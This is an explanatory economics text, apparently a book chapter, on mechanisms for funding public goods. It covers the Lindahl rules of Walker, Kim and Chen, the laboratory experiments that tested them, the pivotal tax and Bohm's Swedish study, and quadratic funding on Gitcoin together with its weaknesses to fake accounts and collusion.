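A government may dislike this result because it leaves the government no say over who gains how much. Anderlini and Siconolfi (1999), in *Efficient Provision of Public Goods with Endogenous Redistribution*, note that under earlier Lindahl rules a government can influence the distribution only by moving money between people beforehand. In their own rule, the government picks the cost shares, and each person submits a request for the good and proposes transfers of money among the others. In equilibrium, the transfers turn the chosen shares into the Lindahl shares. This relies on income affecting what the good is worth to people. In the street example income has no such effect, so Ana's Lindahl share would stay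 at 2 however much money she received.

### Walker's simpler rule

Walker (1981), in *A Simple Incentive Compatible Scheme for Attaining Lindahl Allocations*, found that one number per person is enough. Each person sends a request, m_i, which may be negative, and the council provides the sum of the requests. Person i pays

T_i = [c/n + m_(i+2) − m_(i+1)]·y.

The expression in brackets is person i's price, which depends on two other people's requests but not on m_i. Carla can add an hour of light by asking for one more, and her request does not change the price she pays for it. She therefore takes her price as given, as Lindahl hoped she would. Each request appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign in the list of prices, so the prices add up to c whatever people request.

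The reverse also holds. Given any set of Lindahl shares, one can solve for the requests that produce them.

| | Request, first version | Price | Payment | Gain | Request, second version | Price | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1⅓ | 2 | 12 | 18 | ⅔ | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Ben | 3⅓ | 4 | 24 | 18 | 4⅔ | 4 | 24 | 18 |
| Carla | 1⅓ | 6 | 36 | 18 | ⅔ | 8 | 48 | 18 |
| Sum | 6 | 12 | 72 | 54 | 6 | 12 | 72 | 54 |

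The requests don't reflect how much people want the good, and nobody could guess them from their own tastes alone. Ben asks for the most, although Carla values light more, because his request has to keep Ana's price low and Carla's high.

Two people acting together can also exploit the rule. In the first version, suppose Ana lowers her request by 1 and Ben raises his by 1. The street still gets 6 hours, but Ana's price falls to 1, Ben's falls to 3 and Carla's rises to 8. Ana and Ben then gain 24 each and Carla gains 6, at least until she changes her own request.

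### Requests that never settle

The main weakness of Walker's rule is that people have no obvious way to reach the equilibrium. Suppose the three neighbours start with requests of 1, 3 and 1. These requests give the right prices but one hour too little light. In each round, each neighbour sends the best reply to the others' previous requests.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
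| Start | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Round 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Round 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Round 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Round 4 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −10 |

Each neighbour sees that an hour is missing and adds it, so the total rises by three hours instead of one. Each neighbour then removes the two surplus hours, and the total falls by six. The total's distance from 6 hours doubles in every round. The Groves–Ledyard tax had the same problem when its penalty was small, and a larger penalty solved it. Walker's rule has no such remedy, because multiplying the difference between requests in its price formula by a constant would leave the total on the same path.

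Taking turns makes matters worse. If Carla, Ana and Ben reply in that order, an error in Ben's request grows eightfold each round. If all three neighbours move only a third of the way towards their best reply each time, the total reaches 6 immediately and stays there. But unless the prices were right to begin with, the individual requests still spiral outwards by about 15% a round, and so do the prices.

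The economist T. Kim examined such processes in a 1987 doctoral thesis. Van Essen (2009), in *A Simple Supermodular Mechanism that Implements Lindahl Allocations*, credits the thesis with showing that both Hurwicz's and Walker's rules are quite unstable. In practice, this undermines the defence that people can find a Nash equilibrium by trial and error.

### Adding predictions

In 1993 Kim published a rule that asks each person for a request and a prediction of the total, f_i. The council still provides the sum of the requests. Person i's price per unit is

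c/n − [sum over everyone else of m_j] + [sum over everyone else of f_j]/n,

and person i also pays (f_i − y)²/2 for a wrong prediction.

The best prediction is the true total, so in equilibrium everyone predicts y and the penalties vanish. The price is then c/n + m_i − y/n. On the street, the equilibrium requests are 0 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 4 for Carla, which at least put the neighbours in the right order. People who ask for more than the average pay more than an equal share, and people who ask for less pay less. But Carla can't lower her price by asking for less, because it depends only on what the others request and predict.

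Kim proved that messages settle down under this rule if people adjust them gradually in the direction that raises their payoff. The messages may not settle if people jump straight to their best reply each round. In the street example, jumping would make the swings in the total grow by about 15% a round, though they would shrink by about 18% a round if everyone's marginal value fell by 2 per hour instead of 1.

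Yan Chen generalised the rule in 2002 by multiplying the two sums in the price by a constant k and charging each person d/2 times the squared prediction errors of everybody else. Kim's rule is the special case with k = 1 and d = 0. With larger values, the rule can become supermodular, which means when one person raises a message, everyone else gains more, or loses less, by raising theirs. People then reach the equilibrium under many kinds of learning, provided the council limits the range of messages suitably.

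To choose k and d, the council needs to know an upper limit on how fast marginal values fall. On the street, the smallest values that work are k = 6 and d = 2. With n neighbours, k must be at least 2n, so the price becomes more sensitive to mistaken predictions as the group grows.

Under both rules, the budget balances only if people predict correctly. Suppose the street gets 6 hours but all three neighbours predict 7. Under Kim's rule, the prices add up to 14 instead of 12, and the council collects 13.5 too much, including penalties. Under Chen's rule with k = 6 and d = 2, the prices add up to 24, and the council collects 79.5 too much, which is more than both the cost of the lighting and the 54 that the neighbours could gain from it.

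Van Essen proposed a rule that keeps supermodularity but limits these charges. Each person's price depends on only one neighbour's prediction. They pay only for their own errors and that neighbour's, so adding people to the group does not add penalties to anyone's bill. People can work out their payoff from the total of the others' requests and one prediction, whereas Chen's published formula requires every other person's prediction.

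### Messages that make no sense

In the fourth round of the table above, Walker's rule gives −10 hours of light. Other messages could give someone a bill larger than their wealth. Van Essen notes that the rules of Groves and Ledyard, Hurwicz, Walker, Kim, and Chen can all produce infeasible outcomes like these. This is not a problem if a council waits for an equilibrium before acting, but it is if the council has to carry out whatever people's latest messages imply.

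Tian designed a rule that gives a feasible, balanced outcome whatever messages people send. Each person reports a price, a requested contribution to the total, and how much money they have. As in Walker's rule, the personal prices add up to the unit cost, and nobody's message affects their own price. The council adds up the requests and provides the closest amount that everyone could pay for out of their reported money. Each message also includes a number that lets the sender loosen these limits slightly, which prevents the group from getting stuck at the edge of what it can afford.

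People can report less money than they have, but not more, because the rule would otherwise allocate money that does not exist. Earlier rules of this kind assumed that people lose any money they fail to report. Tian's rule lets them keep and spend it, and still produces exactly the Lindahl outcomes, even though some people may hide part of their wealth in equilibrium.

The rule also assumes that nobody would give up the last of their money for any amount of the public good. Without this assumption, the Lindahl outcomes can violate Maskin monotonicity, and then no rule with these properties can implement them. Tian does not analyse how people would find the equilibrium.

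### Three rules in the laboratory

Two earlier experiments had found that groups using Walker's rule did not converge. Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012) compared that rule with Kim's and Chen's in *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms*. Nine groups of three students at the University of Arizona used each rule for 40 rounds. The students knew their own values but not each other's. After each round they saw everyone's messages, and they had a calculator that showed what they would earn from any combination of messages.

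The good cost 12 per unit, and the subjects valued y units at A·y − y², where A was 22, 16 and 28 for the three subjects. The efficient quantity was 9 units, which gave a joint gain of 243. The Lindahl payments were 36, −18 and 90. The second subject's payment was negative because this person would have preferred fewer than 9 units, and the Lindahl share compensated them for each additional unit.

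| Averages for rounds 31–40 | Walker | Kim | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of requests from equilibrium | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Distance from the efficient amount | 5.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Joint gain before budget imbalances | 100 | 186 | 189 |
| Distance of payments from Lindahl payments | 86 | 30 | 378 |
| Subjects worse off than with no public good | 28% | 6% | 43% |
| Budget imbalance | 0 | 43 | 947 |

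As the theory predicts, requests came closest to equilibrium under Chen's rule and stayed furthest from it under Walker's. But comparing requests makes Chen's rule look better than it is. Its equilibrium requests were about 2.7, 3 and 3.3, so if all three members had requested a third of the efficient amount, they would have been very close to equilibrium. Under Kim's rule, the equilibrium requests were 3, −3 and 9, so the same requests would have been an average of 4 away. Groups obtained amounts of the good that were equally close to efficient under Chen's and Kim's rules.

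The rules differ much more clearly in their budgets. Van Essen and colleagues set k at 21 and d at 8 in Chen's rule. If all three subjects predict one unit too many when the group gets 9 units, that rule collects about 400 too much, while Kim's collects about 20 too much. The features that push people towards equilibrium therefore make small mistakes very expensive. In further sessions with k = 9 and d = 3, the lowest values that keep the rule supermodular here, the imbalance still exceeded the maximum possible gain of 243 in 68% of cases, and requests were further from equilibrium.

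*Are We There Yet?* (Van Essen and Walker, 2018) reports that none of the 1,080 rounds under the three rules produced a Nash equilibrium. Van Essen and Walker also subtract budget imbalances from the joint gain over all 40 rounds. This lowers the gain under Kim's rule from 164 to 101, still above the 79 under Walker's, and the gain under Chen's rule from 163 to −1,051. The calculation counts deficits as losses even though the subjects receive the money. But roughly half of the imbalances were surpluses, and refunding a surplus to the people who paid it would change their incentives.

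### Naming a price and a quantity

After these results, Van Essen and Walker gave up the requirement that every equilibrium be efficient and looked instead for a rule that people could understand and that would do little harm out of equilibrium. *A Simple Market-Like Allocation Mechanism for Public Goods* (Van Essen and Walker, 2015) starts from the observation that with only two people, sharing the cost of a public good is essentially the same problem as agreeing on a trade. Simple markets for private goods do well in the laboratory, so Van Essen and Walker adapted one.

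Each person names a price per unit and the largest amount of the good they would accept at that price. If the prices add up to less than the unit cost, the group gets nothing. Otherwise it gets the smallest amount anyone named, and any excess over the unit cost is returned in equal shares. On the street, the neighbours could offer 2, 4 and 6 per hour for up to 6 hours. If Carla offered 5 instead of 6, they would get no light. If she offered 7, she would pay 6⅔ per hour and the other two would each pay less than they offered.

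The budget balances whatever people propose, and nobody pays more than the price they named. With values like those on the street, Ana can also make sure that no proposal by Ben or Carla leaves her worse off than in the dark, by proposing only terms she would accept. If she would accept 4 hours at 4 each, she would also accept fewer hours at that price or a lower one. The council must know how much each person can afford, because it has to reject offers above that amount.

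These guarantees come with many bad equilibria. If everyone offers 4 per hour for a single hour, nobody can get more light by naming a larger amount alone, and anyone who offers less turns off the lamp. Some equilibria provide no light at all. The Lindahl outcome is also an equilibrium, and Van Essen and Walker prove that it is the only one from which no group, including everyone together, could change its proposals so that all its members gain. This does not show that people would find it without talking to each other.

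To find out, Van Essen and Walker tested the rule on 27 new groups with the same values and costs as in the earlier experiment. The average joint gain was 175 out of 243, close to what the Kim and Chen rules achieved before subtracting their budget imbalances. Only one of the 1,080 outcomes left anyone worse off than with no public good. Groups played an equilibrium in 26% of all rounds and in 44% of the last ten, although this was easier than under the other rules because there were more equilibria.

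Nine groups settled on an equilibrium and stayed there in nearly every later round, but none settled on the Lindahl equilibrium. They provided 6 or 7 units instead of 9, for joint gains of 216 or 231. The simpler dominant-strategy rule, which splits the cost equally and provides the smallest amount any member wants, would also have provided 6 units.

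## Five mechanisms tested in the same laboratory

The experiments described so far used different groups, values and instructions, so their results don't show which rule works best. Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, tested five rules on the same problem. They were voluntary contributions, the Groves–Ledyard tax, an equal-share tax (the Groves–Ledyard tax without its penalty), Walker's rule, and a version of Clarke's pivotal tax for a good whose amount can vary continuously.

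### One problem for twenty groups

Undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) played in groups of five. Four groups used each rule, and each group played 50 rounds with the same members. Subjects knew their own values and the general form of the others' values, but not the others' figures. They had five minutes to try out an on-screen calculator in place of practice rounds, and they could also use it during the game. When they entered hypothetical messages, it showed the amount of the good, their own payment and their profit. A typical subject earned 40 to 50 cents a round.

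A unit of the good cost 100 francs, the experiment's currency, and subject i valued y units at b_i·y − a_i·y². Marginal values fell at different rates, from 2 francs per unit for one subject to 16 for another. The b's added up to 302 and the a's to 21, so the joint gain was

302y − 21y² − 100y = 202y − 21y².

This is largest, at about 486 francs, when y = 4.81. Healy chose an efficient amount that wasn't a round number so that groups wouldn't reach it just by choosing whole numbers.

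| Rule | Equilibrium messages | Amount | Share of possible joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contributions | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 37% |
| Equal-share tax | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 94% |
| Groves–Ledyard, γ = 100 | 1.01, 1.15, 0.97, 0.86, 0.82 | 4.81 | 100% |
| Walker | 12.28, −1.44, −6.77, −2.20, 2.94 | 4.81 | 100% |
| Pivotal tax | true a's and b's | 4.81 | 98% |

Under the equal-share tax, each unit costs every subject 20 francs, and at that price the five subjects want 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 units. The one who wants 7 asks for 6, the largest request allowed. The others then have at least as much as they want, but they can't reduce the total because they can't ask for less than zero. The group gets too much of the good but loses only a small part of the gain.

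### What the groups did

Under voluntary contributions, four of the five subjects had a dominant strategy of giving nothing, and they soon followed it. In the last four rounds, the 95% confidence intervals for their average contributions never exceeded 0.1 units. Groups using the Groves–Ledyard tax also came close to equilibrium.

The equal-share tax and Walker's rule produced no such pattern. One group under the equal-share tax played the equilibrium in seven of the last ten rounds, while another kept returning to a set of messages that was not an equilibrium. Under Walker's rule, the average amount did not differ significantly from the efficient amount in 35 of the 50 rounds, as often as under the Groves–Ledyard tax, but the amounts varied widely. This variation reduces the gains because the loss grows with the square of the distance from the efficient amount. A group that alternated between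 0 and 9.62 units would get the efficient amount on average but gain nothing.

Healy measures efficiency as a share of the highest possible total payoff, including the money subjects had at the start. A group that bought nothing would therefore score 71.18%. Average efficiency under Walker's rule was not significantly above this level in 38 of the 50 rounds, and was significantly below it in four. In equilibrium, Walker's rule guarantees that nobody is worse off than with no public good, but the groups never reached equilibrium.

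The pivotal tax was the most efficient rule, followed by the Groves–Ledyard tax. The average amount under the pivotal tax was not significantly different from the efficient amount in 43 of the 50 rounds, but a test with only four groups can miss moderate differences.

Yet subjects reported both a and b truthfully only 54% of the time overall, and 59% of the time in the last ten rounds. Half of the twenty subjects were honest in at least nine of those ten rounds, but three never were. In 200 rounds of play, the five members of a group never all told the truth in the same round.

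Most of the lies did little harm because subjects could misreport both numbers in a way that left the amount unchanged. For example, one subject had a = 4 and b = 44, so their marginal value was 44 − 8y. Suppose that, given the others' reports, honesty would lead to 5 units, where this marginal value is 4. If the subject reports a = 5 and b = 54, the reported marginal value is 54 − 10y, which is also 4 at 5 units. The group gets the same amount, and the subject pays the same tax. In general, a false report costs nothing if

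reported b − true b = 2·(reported a − true a)·y,

where y is the amount that honesty would produce. On a graph of the two numbers, these reports form a line through the true values.

Half of the dishonest reports were within 1.3 degrees of the line that Healy's model predicted, and 81% were within 10 degrees. The second figure is weaker evidence for the model because most of these lines were nearly vertical. A subject who reported a truthfully and b falsely was therefore usually within 10 degrees of the line, even though that lie changes the amount. But when Healy removed reports with one true number, half of the rest were within 0.83 degrees. The payoffs also support the model, since in 94% of the last twelve rounds no member of the group was losing more than 5 francs, less than a cent, by being dishonest.

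### Replying to the last five rounds

Healy explains these results with a simple model of learning. Each subject expects the others to send the average of their messages from the last k rounds and chooses the best reply to that. Healy compared values of k from 1 to 10 and found that 5 fitted best, though only k = 1 was clearly worse. From round 11 on, the average distance between predicted and actual messages was 0.853 for k = 5, no more than 0.875 for any k from 3 to 10, and 1.049 for k = 1.

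If people in this model send the same messages for six rounds in a row, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because each is replying to exactly what the others send. Whether they get there depends on how strongly they react to each other. Under voluntary contributions, the four subjects with a dominant strategy don't need to predict anything, and the fifth soon learns to expect no contributions from them, so the model reaches equilibrium by round 11.

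Under the Groves–Ledyard tax with γ = 100, a subject who expects the others' total request to rise by one unit raises their own message by only 0.04 to 0.22, so disturbances die out. Under Walker's rule, a subject who expects each of the other four to ask for one more unit asks for four fewer, so the group overshoots as the three neighbours did.

Averaging over several rounds softens this overreaction but doesn't stop the requests from drifting apart. If the three neighbours on the street replied to five-round averages under Walker's rule, the total would settle at 6 hours, but their requests would spiral outwards by about 20% a round. In Healy's groups, marginal values fell at different rates, so the drift in requests also disturbed the total. Healy found Walker's rule unstable for every k he considered.

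With the pivotal tax, the model predicts only that a subject's report will be on the line of equally profitable replies. This line rotates around the subject's true values as the others' reports change, so the honest report is the only one always on it. A subject unsure what the others will report therefore does best to be honest.

For the other four rules, Healy tested whether the model predicted messages better than Nash equilibrium did. The model's advantage came almost entirely from groups that didn't settle. Once a group has settled, the two predictions are nearly the same, so the data can't show which is more accurate. For one of the five subject types under Walker's rule, 39 of the 41 tests with enough statistical power favoured the model. Under the Groves–Ledyard tax, only ten tests had enough power, and on balance they favoured Nash equilibrium.

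### Groves–Ledyard against Walker

Chen and Tang (1998), in *Learning and Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Public Goods Provision*, had already compared Walker's rule with the Groves–Ledyard tax. They used the same two values of γ as Chen and Plott, 1 and 100, but had seven groups for each value and 100 rounds of play. Groups did best with γ = 100, less well with γ = 1 and worst under Walker's rule, whether measured by efficiency, the amount of the good or how close messages came to equilibrium.

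Chen and Tang give two reasons. The first is the cost of a mistake. With the values in Healy's experiment, a subject whose message is one unit away from the best reply loses 1 to 8 francs under Walker's rule and 41 to 48 under the Groves–Ledyard tax with γ = 100. With γ = 1 the loss is only 1.4 to 8.4 francs, so this can't be the main reason why γ = 1 did better than Walker's rule. The second is how a mistake affects everybody else. One person's error directly changes two other people's prices under Walker's rule, but the Groves–Ledyard tax dilutes it because people respond to the average of the others' messages.

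Chen and Tang's evidence on learning is harder to reconcile with Healy's. They found that people mostly repeated whatever had paid well before. A model in which people reply to the history of the others' messages had error scores almost twice as high as models of this kind of learning. Healy did not test the five-round model against models in which people repeat what paid well. The calculator may explain the difference, since it made a best reply easy to find for Healy's subjects, and Arifovic and Ledyard point out that Chen and Tang's subjects had no calculator.

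### Later tests

Later experiments have confirmed that Walker's rule is unstable. When Van Essen and colleagues compared three Lindahl rules, groups using Walker's rule achieved only 26% of the possible joint gain over the last 20 rounds. Those groups had three members and the use of a calculator, so neither larger groups nor a lack of help with the arithmetic can explain the failure.

It is less clear how large γ has to be for the Groves–Ledyard tax to converge. In a survey of experiments on incentive-compatible rules for public goods, reported by Chen (2002), play converged to Nash equilibrium if and only if the rule was supermodular. With Healy's parameter values, the tax is supermodular if γ is above 80, though Healy's model is sure to converge whenever γ is above 30.

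Neither threshold marks a sudden change in behaviour. *A behavioral model for mechanism design* (Arifovic and Ledyard, 2011) reports new experiments at Caltech that tested the learning model behind its simulations. As in the simulations, the time to reach equilibrium first fell and then rose as γ increased. People reached equilibrium a little faster than the simulated agents, but were less stable and slightly less efficient. At γ = 50, which is too low for supermodularity with these values, they behaved almost exactly as the model predicted.

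This confirms that an intermediate γ works best, but it doesn't show how people learn, because simple best replies produced the same pattern on the street. Healy's five-round model even implies that groups of five with Chen and Tang's values would eventually settle when γ = 1, though very slowly.

### What the ranking depends on

Healy's values favored the pivotal tax. In equilibrium, the tax wasted about 12 francs, or 0.7% of the highest possible total payoff but 2.4% of the joint gain from the good. In the second version of the street example, the same rule wastes 8 out of 54, or 15%. Healy warns that people might also report honestly less often if honesty led to a less efficient outcome, which would increase the losses.

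The Groves–Ledyard tax had a different advantage. Healy could choose a γ large enough to make the rule stable because he knew how fast every subject's marginal value fell, which a council would have to guess. With γ = 100, the equilibrium messages were also all close to 1. If all five subjects had sent 1, they would have received 5 units and lost less than 1 franc of the possible 486. Subjects may therefore have found the equilibrium by replying to each other, or they may have just picked an obvious number. The efficient amount was not a round number, which was meant to rule out the second explanation, but it can't do so here.

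Walker's rule had no comparable shortcut. Its equilibrium messages ranged from −6.77 to 12.28, so Healy had to allow messages from −10 to 15, a wider range than under the Groves–Ledyard tax, and careless messages could do more damage. The wider range and the instability both contributed to the poor result, although both come from the rule itself.

The values also stayed the same for all 50 rounds, which made dishonesty under the pivotal tax safer, because a false report that fitted the previous amount usually fitted the next one too. If people's values changed often, such a report would push the amount away from the efficient one, while an honest report would still be best. Healy therefore recommends that rules for repeated use be dynamically stable if they rely on Nash equilibrium, and that they make honesty strictly better than any other report if they rely on dominant strategies. The pivotal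 tax did not meet the second standard, because subjects could report two numbers and many false pairs paid as well as the truth, but it still came first in the experiment.

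## Quadratic funding and other uses outside the laboratory

Nicolaus Tideman had student fraternities use the pivotal tax for real decisions. He reported in *An experiment in the demand-revealing process* (1983) that groups of 10 to 60 found the process somewhat slow but not otherwise difficult. Many members liked being able to show how strongly they felt, but others strongly resisted giving up one person, one vote.

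The tax led to a different outcome from majority rule in about a tenth of the decisions. These reversals raised the members' total benefit by 2.25% of what efficient decisions were worth to them, while the taxes came to 3.04% of that value. A fraternity that discarded the tax money would therefore have done slightly better with majority rule. Larger groups would have done better with the tax, because it shrinks relative to the benefit as membership grows. But the gain over majority rule was small even before subtracting the taxes, which suggests that majorities chose the less valuable option mainly when little was at stake.

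### A statistical service for Swedish municipalities

The Swedish economist Peter Bohm asked two randomly chosen groups to value the same good under different payment rules, rather than looking for one rule under which people do best by answering honestly. One group had a reason to understate how much they valued the good and the other had a reason to overstate it, so the true average should lie between the two groups' averages. If those averages are close together, a government can act on them.

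Bohm had reason to expect a narrow gap. In 1969 he asked 211 randomly selected Stockholm residents what they would pay to watch a new television programme before it was broadcast. Some would pay the amount they stated, some a fixed 5 kronor, and some nothing. Average answers did not differ significantly between these rules, although people who answered a hypothetical question named significantly higher sums. Bohm had explained to his subjects why they might be tempted to misstate their value, urged them to answer truthfully and told them that their answers would be public.

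Bohm and Dufwenberg (2003), in *Politik på prov*, describe how a government commission used the method in 1982. Sweden had asked its municipalities to heat buildings more efficiently, and the national statistics office could help by organising census data on each municipality's buildings. This would cost 200,000 kronor however many municipalities used the data. Half of the 279 municipalities would pay a percentage of the value they stated, with the percentage set so that the payments just covered the cost. The other half would pay a flat 500 kronor. Municipalities that stated too low a value would not get access to the data.

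All but five municipalities answered. The average answer was 827 kronor in the group tempted to understate and 889 in the group tempted to overstate. Multiplying these averages by the 274 municipalities that replied gave a total value between 227,000 and 244,000 kronor, above the cost. Allowing for chance differences between the groups widened the range to 190,000 to 280,000 kronor. The cost fell just inside this wider range, so the commission had to use its judgement. It ordered the service, and 130 municipalities paid for access.

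The 7% gap is encouraging, but the sums were tiny for a municipality, and its officials had little to gain by answering dishonestly. The threat of exclusion also gave them a reason not to answer zero. *A Mechanism for Allocating the Expenses of Public Goods* later proposed two changes to the Swedish rule. One randomises whether a participant has reason to overstate or understate, which weakens both incentives. The other makes honesty a weakly dominant strategy, as it is under the pivotal tax for a yes-or-no project.

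### Television stations as buyers

Public television stations in the United States routinely used a cost-sharing rule. A programme costs about the same to make whether ten stations show it or a hundred, so it is a public good among stations, although a network can exclude those that don't pay. Through the Station Program Cooperative, the stations chose roughly 30 programmes from more than 100 proposals, according to *An Experimental Examination of Auction Mechanisms for Discrete Public Goods* (1982). The stations said which programmes they would buy at the quoted prices, the network divided each programme's cost among the stations that still wanted it, and the stations then reconsidered their choices.

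A station could not get a programme for free while others paid, so it had less reason to hide its interest. But the price rose for the remaining stations whenever one dropped out, so a worthwhile programme could lose all its buyers, as with serial cost sharing.

Ferejohn and Noll (1976), in *An experimental market for public goods*, used the network's data to study the cooperative's first three rounds. Ferejohn, Forsythe and Noll (1979), in *An Experimental Analysis of Decision-making Procedures for Discrete Public Goods*, then built a laboratory version of it to compare with a rule that Green and Laffont had proposed. *Implementing Planning Procedures for the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (1977) concludes that every procedure then available for eliciting true preferences had undesirable properties when a group chooses among whole programmes, so the theory offered no obvious replacement.

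Station executives suspended the cooperative in 1990, and the network planned to replace it with a single head of programming, Jennifer Lawson. In the Los Angeles Times' *Changing the Mix of PBS Programs* (1990), Lawson complained that stations had used the process to promote their own series, "even if they were stale", and would not fund new ones. The president of a Los Angeles station called it beautiful in theory but too slow for the competition of the 1980s. Stations under the new system paid into a common pool instead of buying particular programmes, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

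Neither complaint is about free riding. Some of the largest stations also produced programmes, so their choices depended on what they could earn from a series as well as the value of showing it. Models in which people only buy a public good leave out this earnings motive.

### The square of the sum of the square roots

Quadratic funding is a much newer rule, which an online crowdfunding platform began using with real money soon after its publication. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), which appeared in a journal the following year. People give what they like to a project, and an outside fund tops up their gifts. If person i gives m_i, the project receives

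F = (√m_1 + √m_2 + … + √m_n)².

A project receives 100 in total if one person gives 100, but 10,000 if a hundred people give 1 each. The fund adds 2·√(m_i·m_j) for each pair of contributors i and j, so the match depends on how many people support a project as well as on how much they give.

To see why this leads to the efficient amount, write R for the sum of the square roots. If person i gives slightly more, F rises by R/√m_i for each unit given. The project turns this money into 1/c units of the good per unit of money, and each unit of the good is worth v_i′(y) to person i. They stop giving when one more unit of money brings them exactly one unit of value:

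(v_i′(y)/c)·(R/√m_i) = 1, or v_i′(y) = c·√m_i/R.

If we add this up over everyone who gives, the square roots on the right sum to R and cancel it, leaving the Samuelson condition, v_1′(y) + … + v_n′(y) = c. The match makes up for exactly what Carla ignores under voluntary contributions, which is the value of her gift to Ana and Ben.

Six hours of lighting on the street cost 72, and the three neighbours' marginal values are 2, 4 and 6. The neighbours therefore give 2, 8 and 18, and the fund adds the remaining 44.

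| | Contribution, first version | Gain | Contribution, second version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 28 | 0 | 18 |
| Ben | 8 | 34 | 8 | 34 |
| Carla | 18 | 36 | 32 | 34 |
| Outside fund | 44 | −44 | 32 | −32 |
| Sum | 72 | 54 | 72 | 54 |

Each person contributes their Lindahl payment multiplied by their share of the cost. Ben's Lindahl payment is 24 and his share is a third, so he gives 8. Ana, who loses money under most of the other rules in the second version, pays nothing here and gains 18.

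These contributions are only a Nash equilibrium, and the first version has another in which nobody gives anything. A lone contributor gets no match and pays the full 12 per hour, which is more than an hour is worth to any of the three. But a tiny contribution is enough to upset this bad equilibrium. If Ben gives 0.01, Carla's best reply is to give 5.44.

### Who pays for the match

The proof assumes that the matching money comes from outside the group. If the three neighbours have to cover the match themselves through an equal tax, each takes into account that a larger gift also raises their own tax bill. In equilibrium they buy only 3⅓ hours of light, for a joint gain of 43. The problem disappears if the tax falls on many people who don't contribute. With 300 taxpayers and three contributors, the lamp burns for almost exactly 6 hours, but people on other streets are then paying for it.

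Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, draws its matching fund from large donations by software foundations, companies and non-profit organisations rather than from taxes. According to *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), Gitcoin's staff or other organisers vet the projects, open a funding round for a set period and set the size of the fund in advance, usually at $50,000 to $200,000. Outside organisations also run their own rounds on Gitcoin's software.

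The theory assumes that every project receives its full match, but the matches often add up to more than a fixed fund holds. The simplest remedy is to shrink them all by the same proportion. If the neighbours received half of the prescribed match, they would buy 4.15 hours of light and still gain 49 of the possible 54. If they received 5% of it, they would buy 13 minutes and gain less than 4. The efficiency proof therefore hardly applies to a popular round with a small fund. Such a round still directs money towards projects with many supporters, but each project's match now reduces the others'.

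### Fake accounts and mutual favours

The formula rewards anyone who can pass for several people. A person who splits a gift of $100 equally among ten accounts gets the project $1,000. Fake accounts are worth even more to a project that already has many supporters. If 1,000 people have given $1 each, one more account that gives $1 adds $2,000 to the match. Even if the fund pays only 1% of that, the project's owner profits from any account that costs less than $20 to create.

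Gitcoin's main defence is a digital identity check called Gitcoin Passport. According to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024), it requires users to link social media accounts and put up some tokens. This makes each fake account more expensive, and if the cost is high enough, fake accounts become unprofitable. The check also discourages honest people who want to give a dollar or two, whose gifts the formula weights most heavily.

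Identity checks don't stop real people from coordinating. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) examines project owners who back each other. Suppose two owners have $100 each, and each gives $50 to both projects. With unlimited matching, each project receives (√50 + √50)² = $200, so each owner doubles their money. If one breaks the agreement, the other's project receives only $50. That risk ought to deter them, but on Gitcoin the same projects can return in every round, so an owner can refuse to back a partner who cheated last time.

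Larger rings can survive many defections. If a hundred owners each spread $100 evenly over all hundred projects, every project receives $10,000. Even if only ten keep their word, those ten get their money back. A limited fund reduces these profits, but the ring then takes its money from honest projects.

The same trick works in quadratic voting, a related rule in which a person's influence grows with the square root of the tokens they spend. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers its use by Optimism, a blockchain project that rewards useful work already done. Voters there can't split their tokens among several wallets, but two voters with different favourites can each divide their tokens equally between both. Each favourite then gets √2 times as many votes as it would if each voter backed only their own.

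Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl recognised fraud and collusion as the central weaknesses of their rule and thought collusion the harder of the two. They argued that individual incentives discourage some forms of collusion, and that sharing the proceeds is not enough to sustain it. Suppose 100 people who care nothing for a project give it $100 each and receive $1 million. If they share the money equally, a member who drops out saves $100 but loses $199 of the proceeds, so members have reason to stay. But if an organiser keeps a tenth, each member does best to give about a fifth less than the others, and when everyone does this, contributions keep falling.

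They also recommended audits of small groups that give a lot and attract large matches. Fines should be much larger than the fraud, because most fraudsters escape detection. Audits and fines suit a government better than an internet platform, which may not know where its users live.

Buterin later proposed changing the formula to limit how much each pair of contributors can draw from the fund across all projects. The more often two people support the same projects, the smaller the match for each further overlap. With a strict limit, the two owners who backed each other would attract perhaps $18 in matching instead of $200. Identity checks are still needed because each pair has its own limit, and ten fake accounts make 45 pairs while a hundred make 4,950. The limit also penalises friends who simply like the same things. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl had already noticed this conflict between deterring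 collusion and building a community, since people who discuss which projects deserve money look much like a colluding ring.

The evidence that these repairs work is mostly arithmetic of this kind. It shows which attacks become unprofitable, but a funder can't easily count undetected fake accounts and private agreements, and nobody knows the donors' true values. Gitcoin has used a quadratic rule for years with real money, but its record doesn't show that the projects received the efficient amounts.

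### Letting taxpayers choose

Italy distributes a much larger sum through a simpler rule, which lets taxpayers direct 0.5% of their income tax to an organisation from an official list. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 10 million taxpayers did so in 2017, for a total of over 300 million euros. Free riding hardly arises, because taxpayers owe the money whether or not they name an organisation.

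The money may still end up in the wrong places, because each person can name only one organisation. Suppose Ana likes the library and the park, and Ben likes the park and the museum. If she names the library and he names the museum, each sees only one person's money go to something they like. Both people's money would have gone to something they both like if they had named the park.

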